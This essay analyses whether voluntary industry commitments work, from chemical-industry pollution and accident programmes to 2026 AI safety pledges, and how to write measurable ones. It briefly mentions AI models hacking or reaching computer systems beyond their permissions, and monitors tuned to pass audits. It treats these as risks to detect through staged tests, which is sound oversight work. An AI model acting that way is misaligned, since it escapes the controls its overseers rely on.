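An early version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants appeared to release about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants owned by non-members, but most of that gap came from which companies joined. After correction for this selection, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

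The final version, published in 2013, reported a worse result. Using a sample of 3,278 plants, it estimated that membership increased toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, during a period when pollution at all the plants was falling by 4% a year. The estimate changed so much between versions that it clearly depends heavily on the sample and method, so the exact figure doesn't deserve much trust. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

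An average could hide a group of plants that the programme helped, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group in the programme's early version. Among members' records, one per plant per year, they found a statistically significant reduction in pollution in 77 and a significant increase in 2,459. The programme seemed to do somewhat better at plants that had polluted heavily the year before.

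This method's main weakness is its assumption that the instruments affect pollution only through membership. The assumption fails if Dow's engineers work out how to capture a solvent in New Jersey and then do the same in Louisiana. Companies that belonged to the trade association in the 1980s may also differ from others in lasting ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran several tests for such problems and found none, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

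#### What self-reported emissions can hide

Both evaluations depend on self-reported figures that a government agency collected from the plants. King and Lenox worried that members might look dirtier only because they reported more carefully.

Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes a year and reports 80. It joins the programme, cuts its releases to 95 tonnes, and starts counting properly. Its reported releases rise by 19%, although its real releases fell by 5%. Comparing a plant with itself over time solves this problem if the plant always leaves out the same share, but not if it changes how it counts when it joins. The error could also favour the programme, if members teach each other ways of counting that produce lower numbers.

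The inventory also leaves out plants with fewer than ten full-time employees and plants that handle less than a set amount of a chemical, so a plant can disappear from the data by falling just below either threshold. It doesn't record how much a plant produces either. Both teams used the number of employees as a stand-in, so a plant that doubles its output with the same staff can look dirtier even if it pollutes less per tonne of product. To fill gaps in the employee data, King and Lenox used the plants' own reports of how their output had changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider these reports close to useless, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

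These problems make the size of any effect very uncertain. They could hide a large benefit only if members' reporting or output per worker had improved much more than non-members'. That is possible, especially in the first few years, but neither team found evidence of it.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period, 1988 to 2001, before the programme had any outside certification. They estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, their presentation of the work, defines these as accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

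The size of this effect is also very uncertain. When they instead matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had a similar estimated chance of being in the programme, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. The first estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, so the second is a reduction of about 15% from that baseline. They calculate that even the smaller effect would have saved $180 million a year.

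Two problems with the first method are reasons to prefer the smaller figure. The first method also gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the programme's codes, nearly twice the reduction in all accidents. If the narrower group is part of the total, both figures can be right only if other accidents became more common, so the method may well overstate the reduction. It also relies on pressure over pollution affecting accidents only by making companies join, but a company that replaces old equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may get a safer plant as well. Matching has a different weakness, because it can balance only the differences that researchers have data on.

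The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues (2014) applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme worked only in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

An unchecked programme may reduce accidents but not pollution because companies have a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and is almost impossible to hide, whereas a few extra tonnes of emissions mostly harm people downwind. Responsible Care mostly offered advice, meetings and mild embarrassment. Advice is useful to a company that already wants to avoid explosions, but gives it little reason to pay for cleaner air. None of these evaluations tested this explanation directly.

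### What happened when auditors arrived

The American association resisted independent audits until 2002, on the grounds that a company's own commitment should be enough. It then replaced the codes with a new management system and required every member to have an independent auditor certify that system. Audits began in 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and must renew the certificate every three years.

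Critics outside the industry may have had some influence. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became mandatory with the change at other chemical plants, using instrumental variables to correct for selection. They detected no average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years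 and also found no statistically significant effect.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. They visited headquarters and plants to confirm that the company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress. The standard required no particular level of emissions, so a company could pass without reducing them.

Government rules also came to cover more of the original Responsible Care activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues' draft. By the time the auditors arrived, the law required all companies to do much of what members had promised, so certification had less to add.

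The studies may also have missed a real effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any that prepared early would have improved before the date when the researchers expected a change. The draft treats every member as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007. Serious accidents are also so rare that even a useful reduction could be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

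### The industry's own account

The chemical industry has presented Responsible Care as a success. On the British programme's tenth anniversary, Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000) reported that the industry was keen to celebrate its achievements, while critics called for stronger regulation. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council responded to King and Lenox's research by saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He also noted that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care.

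The summit's recognition isn't evidence about emissions. Yosie's point about the reforms was fair, because King and Lenox's data ended in 1996. But the later evaluations tested the reformed programme, or at least its certification, and didn't find the improvement his answer implied.

The industry's best evidence is that its pollution fell sharply. King and Lenox themselves report that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by nearly half over the period they studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in a footnote that members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Compounded over ten years, that is a fall of about 72% for members and 23% for non-members.

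However, members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster whether or not they are members, possibly because they haven't yet made the cheap and easy changes. The advantage disappears when researchers compare members with non-members that were similar at the start. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

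The programme seems to have done better at its other aim, improving the industry's standing. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. The programme may also have impressed regulators. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although they were no less likely to be inspected overall.

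Members got some relief from scrutiny, but the pollution that the scrutiny was meant to control fell no faster than it would have otherwise. This is close to the free riding described earlier, except that all members could benefit, including companies that took the codes seriously.

### Ski resorts and supermarkets

Two programmes in very different industries had results similar to Responsible Care's, though there is much less evidence on both. The comparison is useful because chemical companies are unusually polluting and unpopular, so Responsible Care might be a special case.

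In 2000 the American ski industry's trade association launched Sustainable Slopes, environmental principles for ski resorts. Like the early Responsible Care, it relied on participants to monitor themselves and declare that they were complying. Rivera and de Leon (2004) compared ski areas in the western United States using outside groups' environmental ratings, and found that participants tended to have lower ratings than non-participants. Li and colleagues (2014) summarise a 2006 follow-up that found no evidence that participants performed better. The number of resorts is small, and a campaign group's rating is a much rougher measure than a record of emissions, so these studies provide little evidence of how large any effect was.

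England's Public Health Responsibility Deal began in 2011. The government invited food companies, alcohol producers, supermarkets and other organisations to choose from a list of pledges on diet, drinking, exercise and health at work. Participants reported on their own progress. Cécile Knai and colleagues, who evaluated the scheme, concluded that it had not met its objectives, largely because participants' interests shaped which pledges were listed and which they chose. Many of the actions companies reported were already under way when they signed up. The evaluators had to rely heavily on the companies' own plans and progress reports and had no good comparison group, so they could judge what companies had promised more reliably than they could measure any effect on health.

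### Which form of the thesis fits

The strong form of the thesis, that a pledge achieves nothing without outside checks, fits the emissions data and both of the smaller cases. The accident results are the main evidence against it. If membership cut serious accidents in the 1990s, even by 15%, an unchecked programme saved lives and the strong form is false. Its defenders could reply that employers had to report such accidents to the government, so outsiders were in effect measuring this part of the pledge. But plants also had to report their emissions, and members' emissions didn't fall any faster. The accident evidence is too unstable to settle the matter, but it makes the strong form hard to assert with confidence.

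The weak form makes two claims, and these cases support one much better than the other. The first is that unchecked pledges achieve less than checked ones. The closest thing to a direct test came when Responsible Care brought in auditors, and researchers found no difference. This doesn't refute the claim, since the auditors weren't checking emissions, but it does mean hiring an outside auditor isn't enough to make a pledge work.

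There is much better support for the second half, that nobody can tell how much an unchecked pledge achieves. For the programme's first decade, most of what the public knew about members' compliance came from the companies' own assessments and a campaign group's phone calls. Two decades after the programme began, one research team had estimated its effect on pollution twice, once as an increase of 3% to 5%, which was not statistically significant, and once as an increase of 15.9%. Those estimates were possible only because a separate law required every large plant to report its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

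## How to write a commitment that can be measured

A law made companies report the data relevant to Responsible Care. Without such a law, whether anyone can tell if a commitment worked depends heavily on its wording.

### The parts of a testable commitment

A commitment is testable if two people who disagree about a company would still agree, after seeing the same evidence, on whether it kept its word. "We are committed to the highest standards of tank safety" fails, because the depot owner could do almost anything and claim to have kept it. A testable version might read:

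> From January 2027, Riverside Solvents will open and inspect each of the forty tanks at its Mill Lane depot every month. In 2026 it inspected them once a quarter. By 31 January 2028 it will publish how many of the 480 inspections due in 2027 it completed. An inspection counts only if the log contains a dated photograph of the tank's interior and a reading of its wall thickness.

This wording has seven parts that the vague one lacks:

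- a named actor (Riverside Solvents)
- a specific act (opening and inspecting a tank)
- a scope (forty tanks at one depot)
- a deadline (every month, with a report by 31 January 2028)
- a starting level (once a quarter)
- a stated measure (inspections completed out of 480)
- a statement of what evidence suffices (the photograph and the reading)

A commitment that leaves out who is responsible, what it covers or how it will be measured gives the company an excuse. When an industry makes a promise jointly, each member can blame the others for missing it. If the promise doesn't define its scope, a company can move the solvent into rented tanks and inspect only the old ones. If it names no measure, outsiders have to invent one, as researchers did when they built a 30-indicator rubric to grade the 2023 White House promises. The company can then dispute the rubric.

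Even a useful starting level can mislead if performance was already improving. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and they had met most of their targets by 2000. Only the cement industry had enough historical data to show how much of the improvement was due to the promise. After the promise, its fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate as in the previous two decades, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a review of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The depot's pledge should therefore include its inspection counts for several earlier years.

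Some evidence suggests that firmer goals bring better results. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and linked their disappointing results partly to weak goals. Darnall said in Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) that specific and challenging goals lead to higher performance. But companies that accept challenging goals may already have intended to improve, so part of the difference could be a selection effect.

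### When to count acts and when to count harm

Process measures are usually cheaper than outcome measures. They are also fairer in one respect, because a company controls its own inspections but not the weather that causes a spill. They mislead when the acts they count vary in quality. A two-hour inspection and a five-minute check each add one to the depot's total, so an owner who is short of staff will do more five-minute checks. They also mislead when the act has little to do with the harm, as when a company inspects its tanks but the leaks are in the hoses.

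A yes-or-no process measure provides even less information. A US law of 1990 required companies to report whether they had cut toxic releases through source reduction, but not how much of the cut came from it. Source reduction means producing less toxic waste, for example by switching to a harmless chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to ask for more detail in 1991, but the White House budget office refused permission, citing the burden on industry and the lack of specific legal authority. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the EPA therefore couldn't tell how much source reduction had achieved, although it promoted source reduction as the best method.

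Outcome measures avoid these problems when the harm is common enough to count, but they are close to useless for rare disasters. Suppose again that a pledge halves a depot's yearly chance of a catastrophic explosion from 2% to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of depot operation with the pledge, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With fifty depots in each group, that would take 46 years. The half-dozen companies that build the most advanced AI models could never supply enough data.

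For dangers like these, a staged test is often the best available measure. An engineer could release a little harmless gas beside a tank and time how long the alarm takes to close the valve. This tests whether the safeguard works, which is more informative than counting how often someone serviced it. The engineer can repeat the test hundreds of times, but a real leak may not resemble the staged one.

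### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's first voluntary programme, 33/50, is a good test of how well a numerical target and a deadline work without independent validation. It began in 1991 and covered 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. Its goal was to cut national releases of these chemicals, and transfers of them to other sites for treatment or disposal, to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. Progress was easy to follow because larger plants already had to report these amounts to the Toxic Release Inventory.

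Joining was free, and leaving carried no penalty. The EPA offered certificates, favourable publicity and a chance to share technical information (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). It also promised that joining would not affect enforcement, according to a statement that Innes and Sam quote.

The programme succeeded by its own measure. Releases and transfers halved from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, a year ahead of target. EPA's *33/50 Program: The Final Record* (1999) attributes the drop mainly to participants, who cut their releases and transfers by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for other companies.

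However, the national goal didn't specify which companies had to meet it. It covered every plant that reported the chemicals, including those owned by the 87% of eligible companies that never joined, so no company could be said to have broken it. Companies could break only their own pledges, and the EPA let them choose the terms. Some tied their goals to production or used a different starting year, and others gave no number. When the programme ended, the EPA counted 593 companies that had met their pledges and 186 that had not. It couldn't calculate a result for the other 515, about 40% of participants.

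#### How much did it cause?

GAO examined the figures up to 1992 and found that about 40% of the reduction had happened before the programme existed. Companies that hadn't joined accounted for 26%. The EPA replied that it had chosen 1988 as the baseline because that year had the best data when the programme began, that it wanted to recognise earlier efforts, and that the programme had probably influenced some companies that stayed out.

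A rough difference-in-differences comparison based on the totals in the EPA's final report is much less favourable to the programme than the 64% and 40% figures. The table shows the average yearly fall in releases and transfers, calculated from those totals.

| | Before (1988–90) | During (1990–95) | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 3.8 points faster |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.9 points faster |

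Before the programme began, participants were already cutting their releases three times as fast as non-participants. After it began, both groups sped up, and non-participants sped up slightly more. This doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, because two years is a short time to judge a trend and the programme may have influenced non-participants too. But the participants' larger total reduction is weak evidence that it worked.

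Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States was also phasing them out under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. Releases of one of them, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88%. The EPA acknowledges that the phase-out produced the largest reductions, but adds that the total for the other 15 chemicals still fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995.

Economists who have tried to separate the programme's effect from these other causes disagree. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found, after correcting for selection effects, that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, which could explain why they were willing to pay for the reductions.

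*Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), by Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, examined the programme's effect on companies. In a 2011 paper, they described the research on companies, including their own paper and Khanna and Damon's (a different Khanna), as mixed, and the programme's effect as an open question. They studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, and compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. Making a commitment was not associated with lower releases.

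That comparison may be too strict, because a company that had promised a cut might have made it at plants that had not separately signed up. If so, the comparison plants were also responding to the programme. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used commitments by individual plants but found significantly faster reductions among participants. An earlier version of their analysis included plants whose parent companies never joined, and Vidovic and Khanna had left those plants out. The choice of comparison group may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

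The programme's estimated effect also depends on which chemicals a study includes. Resources describes several sophisticated studies that linked participation to lower releases, and one that excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that participation raised releases. The target made it easy to see that releases had halved, but two decades of research did not settle how much of the fall the programme caused.

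### The White House Accord

The executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to four layers of controls and audits. All four have an identifiable actor, since each company makes the promises for itself, but they lack most of the other parts of a measurable commitment.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that this layer covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and that companies should also ensure their models don't hack or access computer systems in unintended ways. The scope is reasonably clear, but the layer doesn't specify how good the monitoring must be, so a company could claim compliance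 whether it catches half of its models' break-in attempts or nearly all of them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the Accord, asked which agency or document would determine whether the controls were "robust".

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems the team finds. Judging the team by the share of known problems that the company has fixed would reward it for not looking hard. A team that finds ten problems and gets nine fixed would score better than one that finds a hundred and gets eighty fixed.

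Under the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs, what makes it independent, how it should test the controls or what it must report. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring a firm to read its policies for a week.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. This could matter a great deal, since directors can overrule managers who want to release a model quickly. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem, and companies don't have to publish the audit reports. Outsiders would be unable to tell whether a committee had delayed a dangerous release or had filed the report and done nothing.

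#### What the new dates add

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the deadlines cover four central goals of the Accord. The White House statement, which CNA quotes in part, contains five promises. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes one of them more fully. Under that promise, the companies must announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the end of December, not the controls themselves. These were the latest published steps as of 4 December.

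| Promise | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | What the auditor will test, and when it will report |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | When the controls must be working |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How demanding the standards are, and who may read them |
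| "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What the committee does if the company isn't complying |

Before the meeting, a company with no auditor could say it was still looking. Now that there is a deadline, saying so from 1 January 2027 would be admitting that the company had missed it. The roadmap is also easy to check because a company must announce it publicly. The remaining promises are harder to check unless companies volunteer the information, and the word "aim" means a company whose committee never meets could still claim to have tried.

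None of the dates is a deadline for completing an audit. The order is also odd, since the companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be checking a company against standards it had helped write.

#### One clause rewritten

The third layer would be testable if a company promised something like this (the company and all the figures are invented):

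> Between 1 April and 30 June 2027, an auditor that does no other work for Company A will test the monitoring of every model that the company's staff or customers are using on 1 April. For each model, the auditor will stage 200 attempts to reach computer systems outside the model's permissions. Company A will detect at least 190 of them within ten minutes. In a trial in January 2027 it detected 150. By 31 July 2027 the auditor will publish a report giving the number of attempts staged and detected for each model and listing any test the company prevented. Company A has kept this commitment only if the auditor publishes the report on time and it shows at least 190 detections for every model and no prevented tests.

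This clause has all seven parts. It measures the result of a staged test because break-ins that cause a catastrophe are hopefully too rare to count. It covers internal models, so the company can't avoid the test by delaying a public release. The last condition prevents the company from passing by refusing the tests it expects to fail.

The clause is still imperfect. Chance affects the result, because monitoring that catches 93% of attempts in the long run would catch at least 190 out of 200 about one time in six. Staging more attempts would reduce this problem. A larger problem is that a model might do something the auditor never thought to stage. The auditor would also need considerable access to the company's systems, which an evaluator working inside the company might get more easily than a visiting one.

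### How companies game a measure

Once Company A has promised 190 detections, it has a reason to tune its monitoring to the kinds of attempts auditors tend to stage. Its score could rise to 198 without the company getting any better at catching unfamiliar attempts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

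An easy way to improve a reported number is to change how it is calculated. Plants that reported to the Toxic Release Inventory could choose a new method of estimating their releases each year. GAO describes a Virginia plant whose reported methanol releases fell from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in one year because it had switched methods. In a sample of plants that reported in 1989 and 1990, 24% had changed methods. Some of these changes raised the reported figure, so they weren't all attempts to look better, but overall they lowered it.

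Sometimes the change comes from the people who collect the data. In 1989 the EPA allowed plants to report ammonium sulfate as ammonia, for sensible scientific reasons. The result was a fall of about 400 million pounds that existed only on paper and made up more than a quarter of the total reduction in toxic releases that industry reported between 1988 and 1991. (Ammonium sulfate was not one of the 33/50 chemicals, so this did not affect that programme's headline figure.)

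A company can also move the harm outside the commitment's scope. The 33/50 totals left out waste that plants sent elsewhere to be recycled or burned for energy. A plant could therefore report a cut by sending its solvent to a recycler, even if it used as much solvent as before. The EPA accepted recycling as a way to meet the goal, and recycling may well be better than releasing the chemical, but it is not the pollution prevention the agency said it preferred.

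#### Hiding the test

The usual defence against tuning is to keep the test secret. AI models are compared using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them, so some evaluators withhold theirs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens to a whole market when evaluators withhold their questions.

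The simulated market had six AI developers, 51 customer groups, investors, a regulator, news media and eventually 13 benchmarks. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, and customers chose among them partly on their published scores. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors in ten runs of each version of the market, and simple fixed rules made them in fifty more. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's score on a benchmark and how well the developer satisfied the customers whose needs that benchmark best matched.

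When the evaluator withheld all the test items instead of publishing them, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With the fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

The gap widened because hidden items in the simulation test a slightly different mix of skills from public ones. A model that scores 0.5 for medical knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning would get 0.605 on a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35. If the hidden version weighted them equally, the model would get 0.65 without being any more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation had put more effort into reasoning than knowledge because most benchmarks rewarded it, so giving reasoning more weight inflated their models' scores.

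This result depends on the researchers' assumption that hidden and public items differ in this way, and they did not test whether this is true of any real benchmark. When they gave both versions identical weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. They also calculated customer satisfaction with their own formula and left out the internal tests that AI companies use in their safety frameworks. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They outline, but do not run, a version in which a regulator checks voluntary safety commitments and penalises violations.

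Company A's auditor should keep the 200 staged attempts secret but publish how many belong to each type, such as stolen passwords or attempts to reach the open internet. Otherwise, if the score rose next year, readers couldn't tell whether the monitoring had improved or the auditor had chosen easier attempts.

### The cost of precision

Precise commitments can go out of date. A company that promises in 2027 to detect 190 staged break-ins might find by 2029 that its models can get around permissions in a way that no auditor has a test for. It could then keep spending money on the old test because it promised to. The National Law Review argues that a general duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age considerably better than detailed technical rules. The Cato Institute also sees the Accord's flexibility as a strength, because AI systems change quickly.

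This is a good reason not to fix one test forever, but it doesn't justify leaving the test out. A company can make the general duty permanent and put the numbers in an annex that expires each year, so it has to renew or replace them. When it replaces a measure, it should report results under both measures for a year. If plants had done this with ammonium sulfate, anyone could have seen that the 400 million pounds disappeared only because the measure changed. The company should also have to announce a change before the test period starts. Otherwise, it could wait for a bad result and then declare the measure obsolete.

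The other objection is that fewer companies will sign a precise commitment, and evidence from an EPA program of the same period supports it. The Early Reductions Program gave plants six extra years to comply with new air pollution standards if they first cut their hazardous emissions by 90% to 95% and documented their starting level. Although this reward was more valuable than a certificate, only 40 applications were active by September 1994, and the EPA estimated that they came from fewer than 10% of eligible plants. In one branch of the chemical industry, companies had withdrawn 33 of their 53 applications. Industry representatives told GAO that documenting past emissions was costly and difficult. They also blamed the EPA's delays in writing the standards and the risk of buying equipment before they knew the final requirements, so precision explains only part of the low participation.

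Of the largest polluters that the EPA approached, 64% joined its 33/50 program, which had a number and a deadline but let each company set its own goal. Britain's climate agreements of 2001 had even higher participation. They set numerical targets for energy use or carbon emissions, offered relatively strong incentives, and covered virtually all of the roughly 12,000 eligible sites, according to Resources. Emissions in the first two years were well below the targets, but the agreements seem to have achieved only modest reductions beyond what companies would have made anyway. Companies may be willing to accept a precise target if it is easy to meet.

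Losing signatories by making a commitment precise matters more for some dangers than for others. Three depots that sign a precise pledge and each prevent five spills a year protect a river better than ten that sign a vague pledge and each prevent one. For rare disasters, the total risk depends mostly on the most careless companies, which are the least likely to sign a commitment that would expose them.

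## What outside scoring of AI companies' commitments has found

When AI companies made their first pledges in 2023, no law required them to report safety data the way American factories report toxic releases. Outsiders checking whether the companies kept their pledges had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish. Several groups have used this material to score the companies.

### The White House promises of 2023

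*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight promises they had made to the White House. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The promises didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, the promise about societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

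A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues accepted technical reports, blog posts and policies available by 31 December 2024, but excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and all four then discussed their disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Two people who each answer yes about half the time would agree on about half the questions by chance, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

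The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points) and Apple lowest with 13.3% (4 points), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more across the eight promises than across the companies.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
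| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by simulating attacks and misuse | 3 | 35% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme for detecting threats from insiders. (A chart in the paper puts the average at 22.9%, but it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

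All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only they showed that they tested for every danger the promise listed. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect.

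The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points account for less than 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

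### What a score can show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for example, tested its image generator internally but didn't make clear which risks it tested for, so it got no point for internal testing. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that kept all eight promises but published only what that promise required could score as little as 7 out of 30, or 23%.

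A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company had no good reason to stay silent. A reward for reporting flaws won't attract many people unless they know it exists, so the eight companies that scored zero on rewards probably weren't running large secret programmes. Those zeros are fairly good evidence of a broken promise. The zeros on weight security are much weaker evidence, because a company may not want to describe how it protects its weights when the description could help a thief.

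A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' servers, so they took the documents at face value. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other behaviour seemed to contradict it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

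Half of the sixteen companies made no image, video or audio models, so the labelling promise didn't apply to them, but they received points for it by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9% on labelling, so labelling would still be the highest-scoring promise if only they were counted.

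The total also depends on how many indicators each promise has. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so a company with no documented security for its weights could still score 90% overall. If each promise counted equally, the average would be slightly under 50%.

Scores based on public evidence can't test the prediction, from the theory of incentives described earlier, that companies will keep visible promises more often than hidden ones. Companies scored much higher on public reporting than on security, which is consistent with the prediction. But public documents contain less evidence about security, so the scores would look the same if companies had kept both promises equally well.

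The scores also can't show what the pledge changed. Wang and colleagues searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, and some of the practices they credited were even older. Adobe earned a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition it announced in 2019 that promotes labels showing where digital content came from. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior.

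An earlier, less formal check had broadly similar results. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out their promises, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing, labelling and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The two checks aren't fully independent, because both relied heavily on the companies' own accounts.

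### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The other thirteen original signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish theirs. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty.

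METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It shows that eleven of the twenty companies had published a framework by about March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Several of the frameworks appeared in the days before the summit, and xAI's was a draft. Nvidia published one later.

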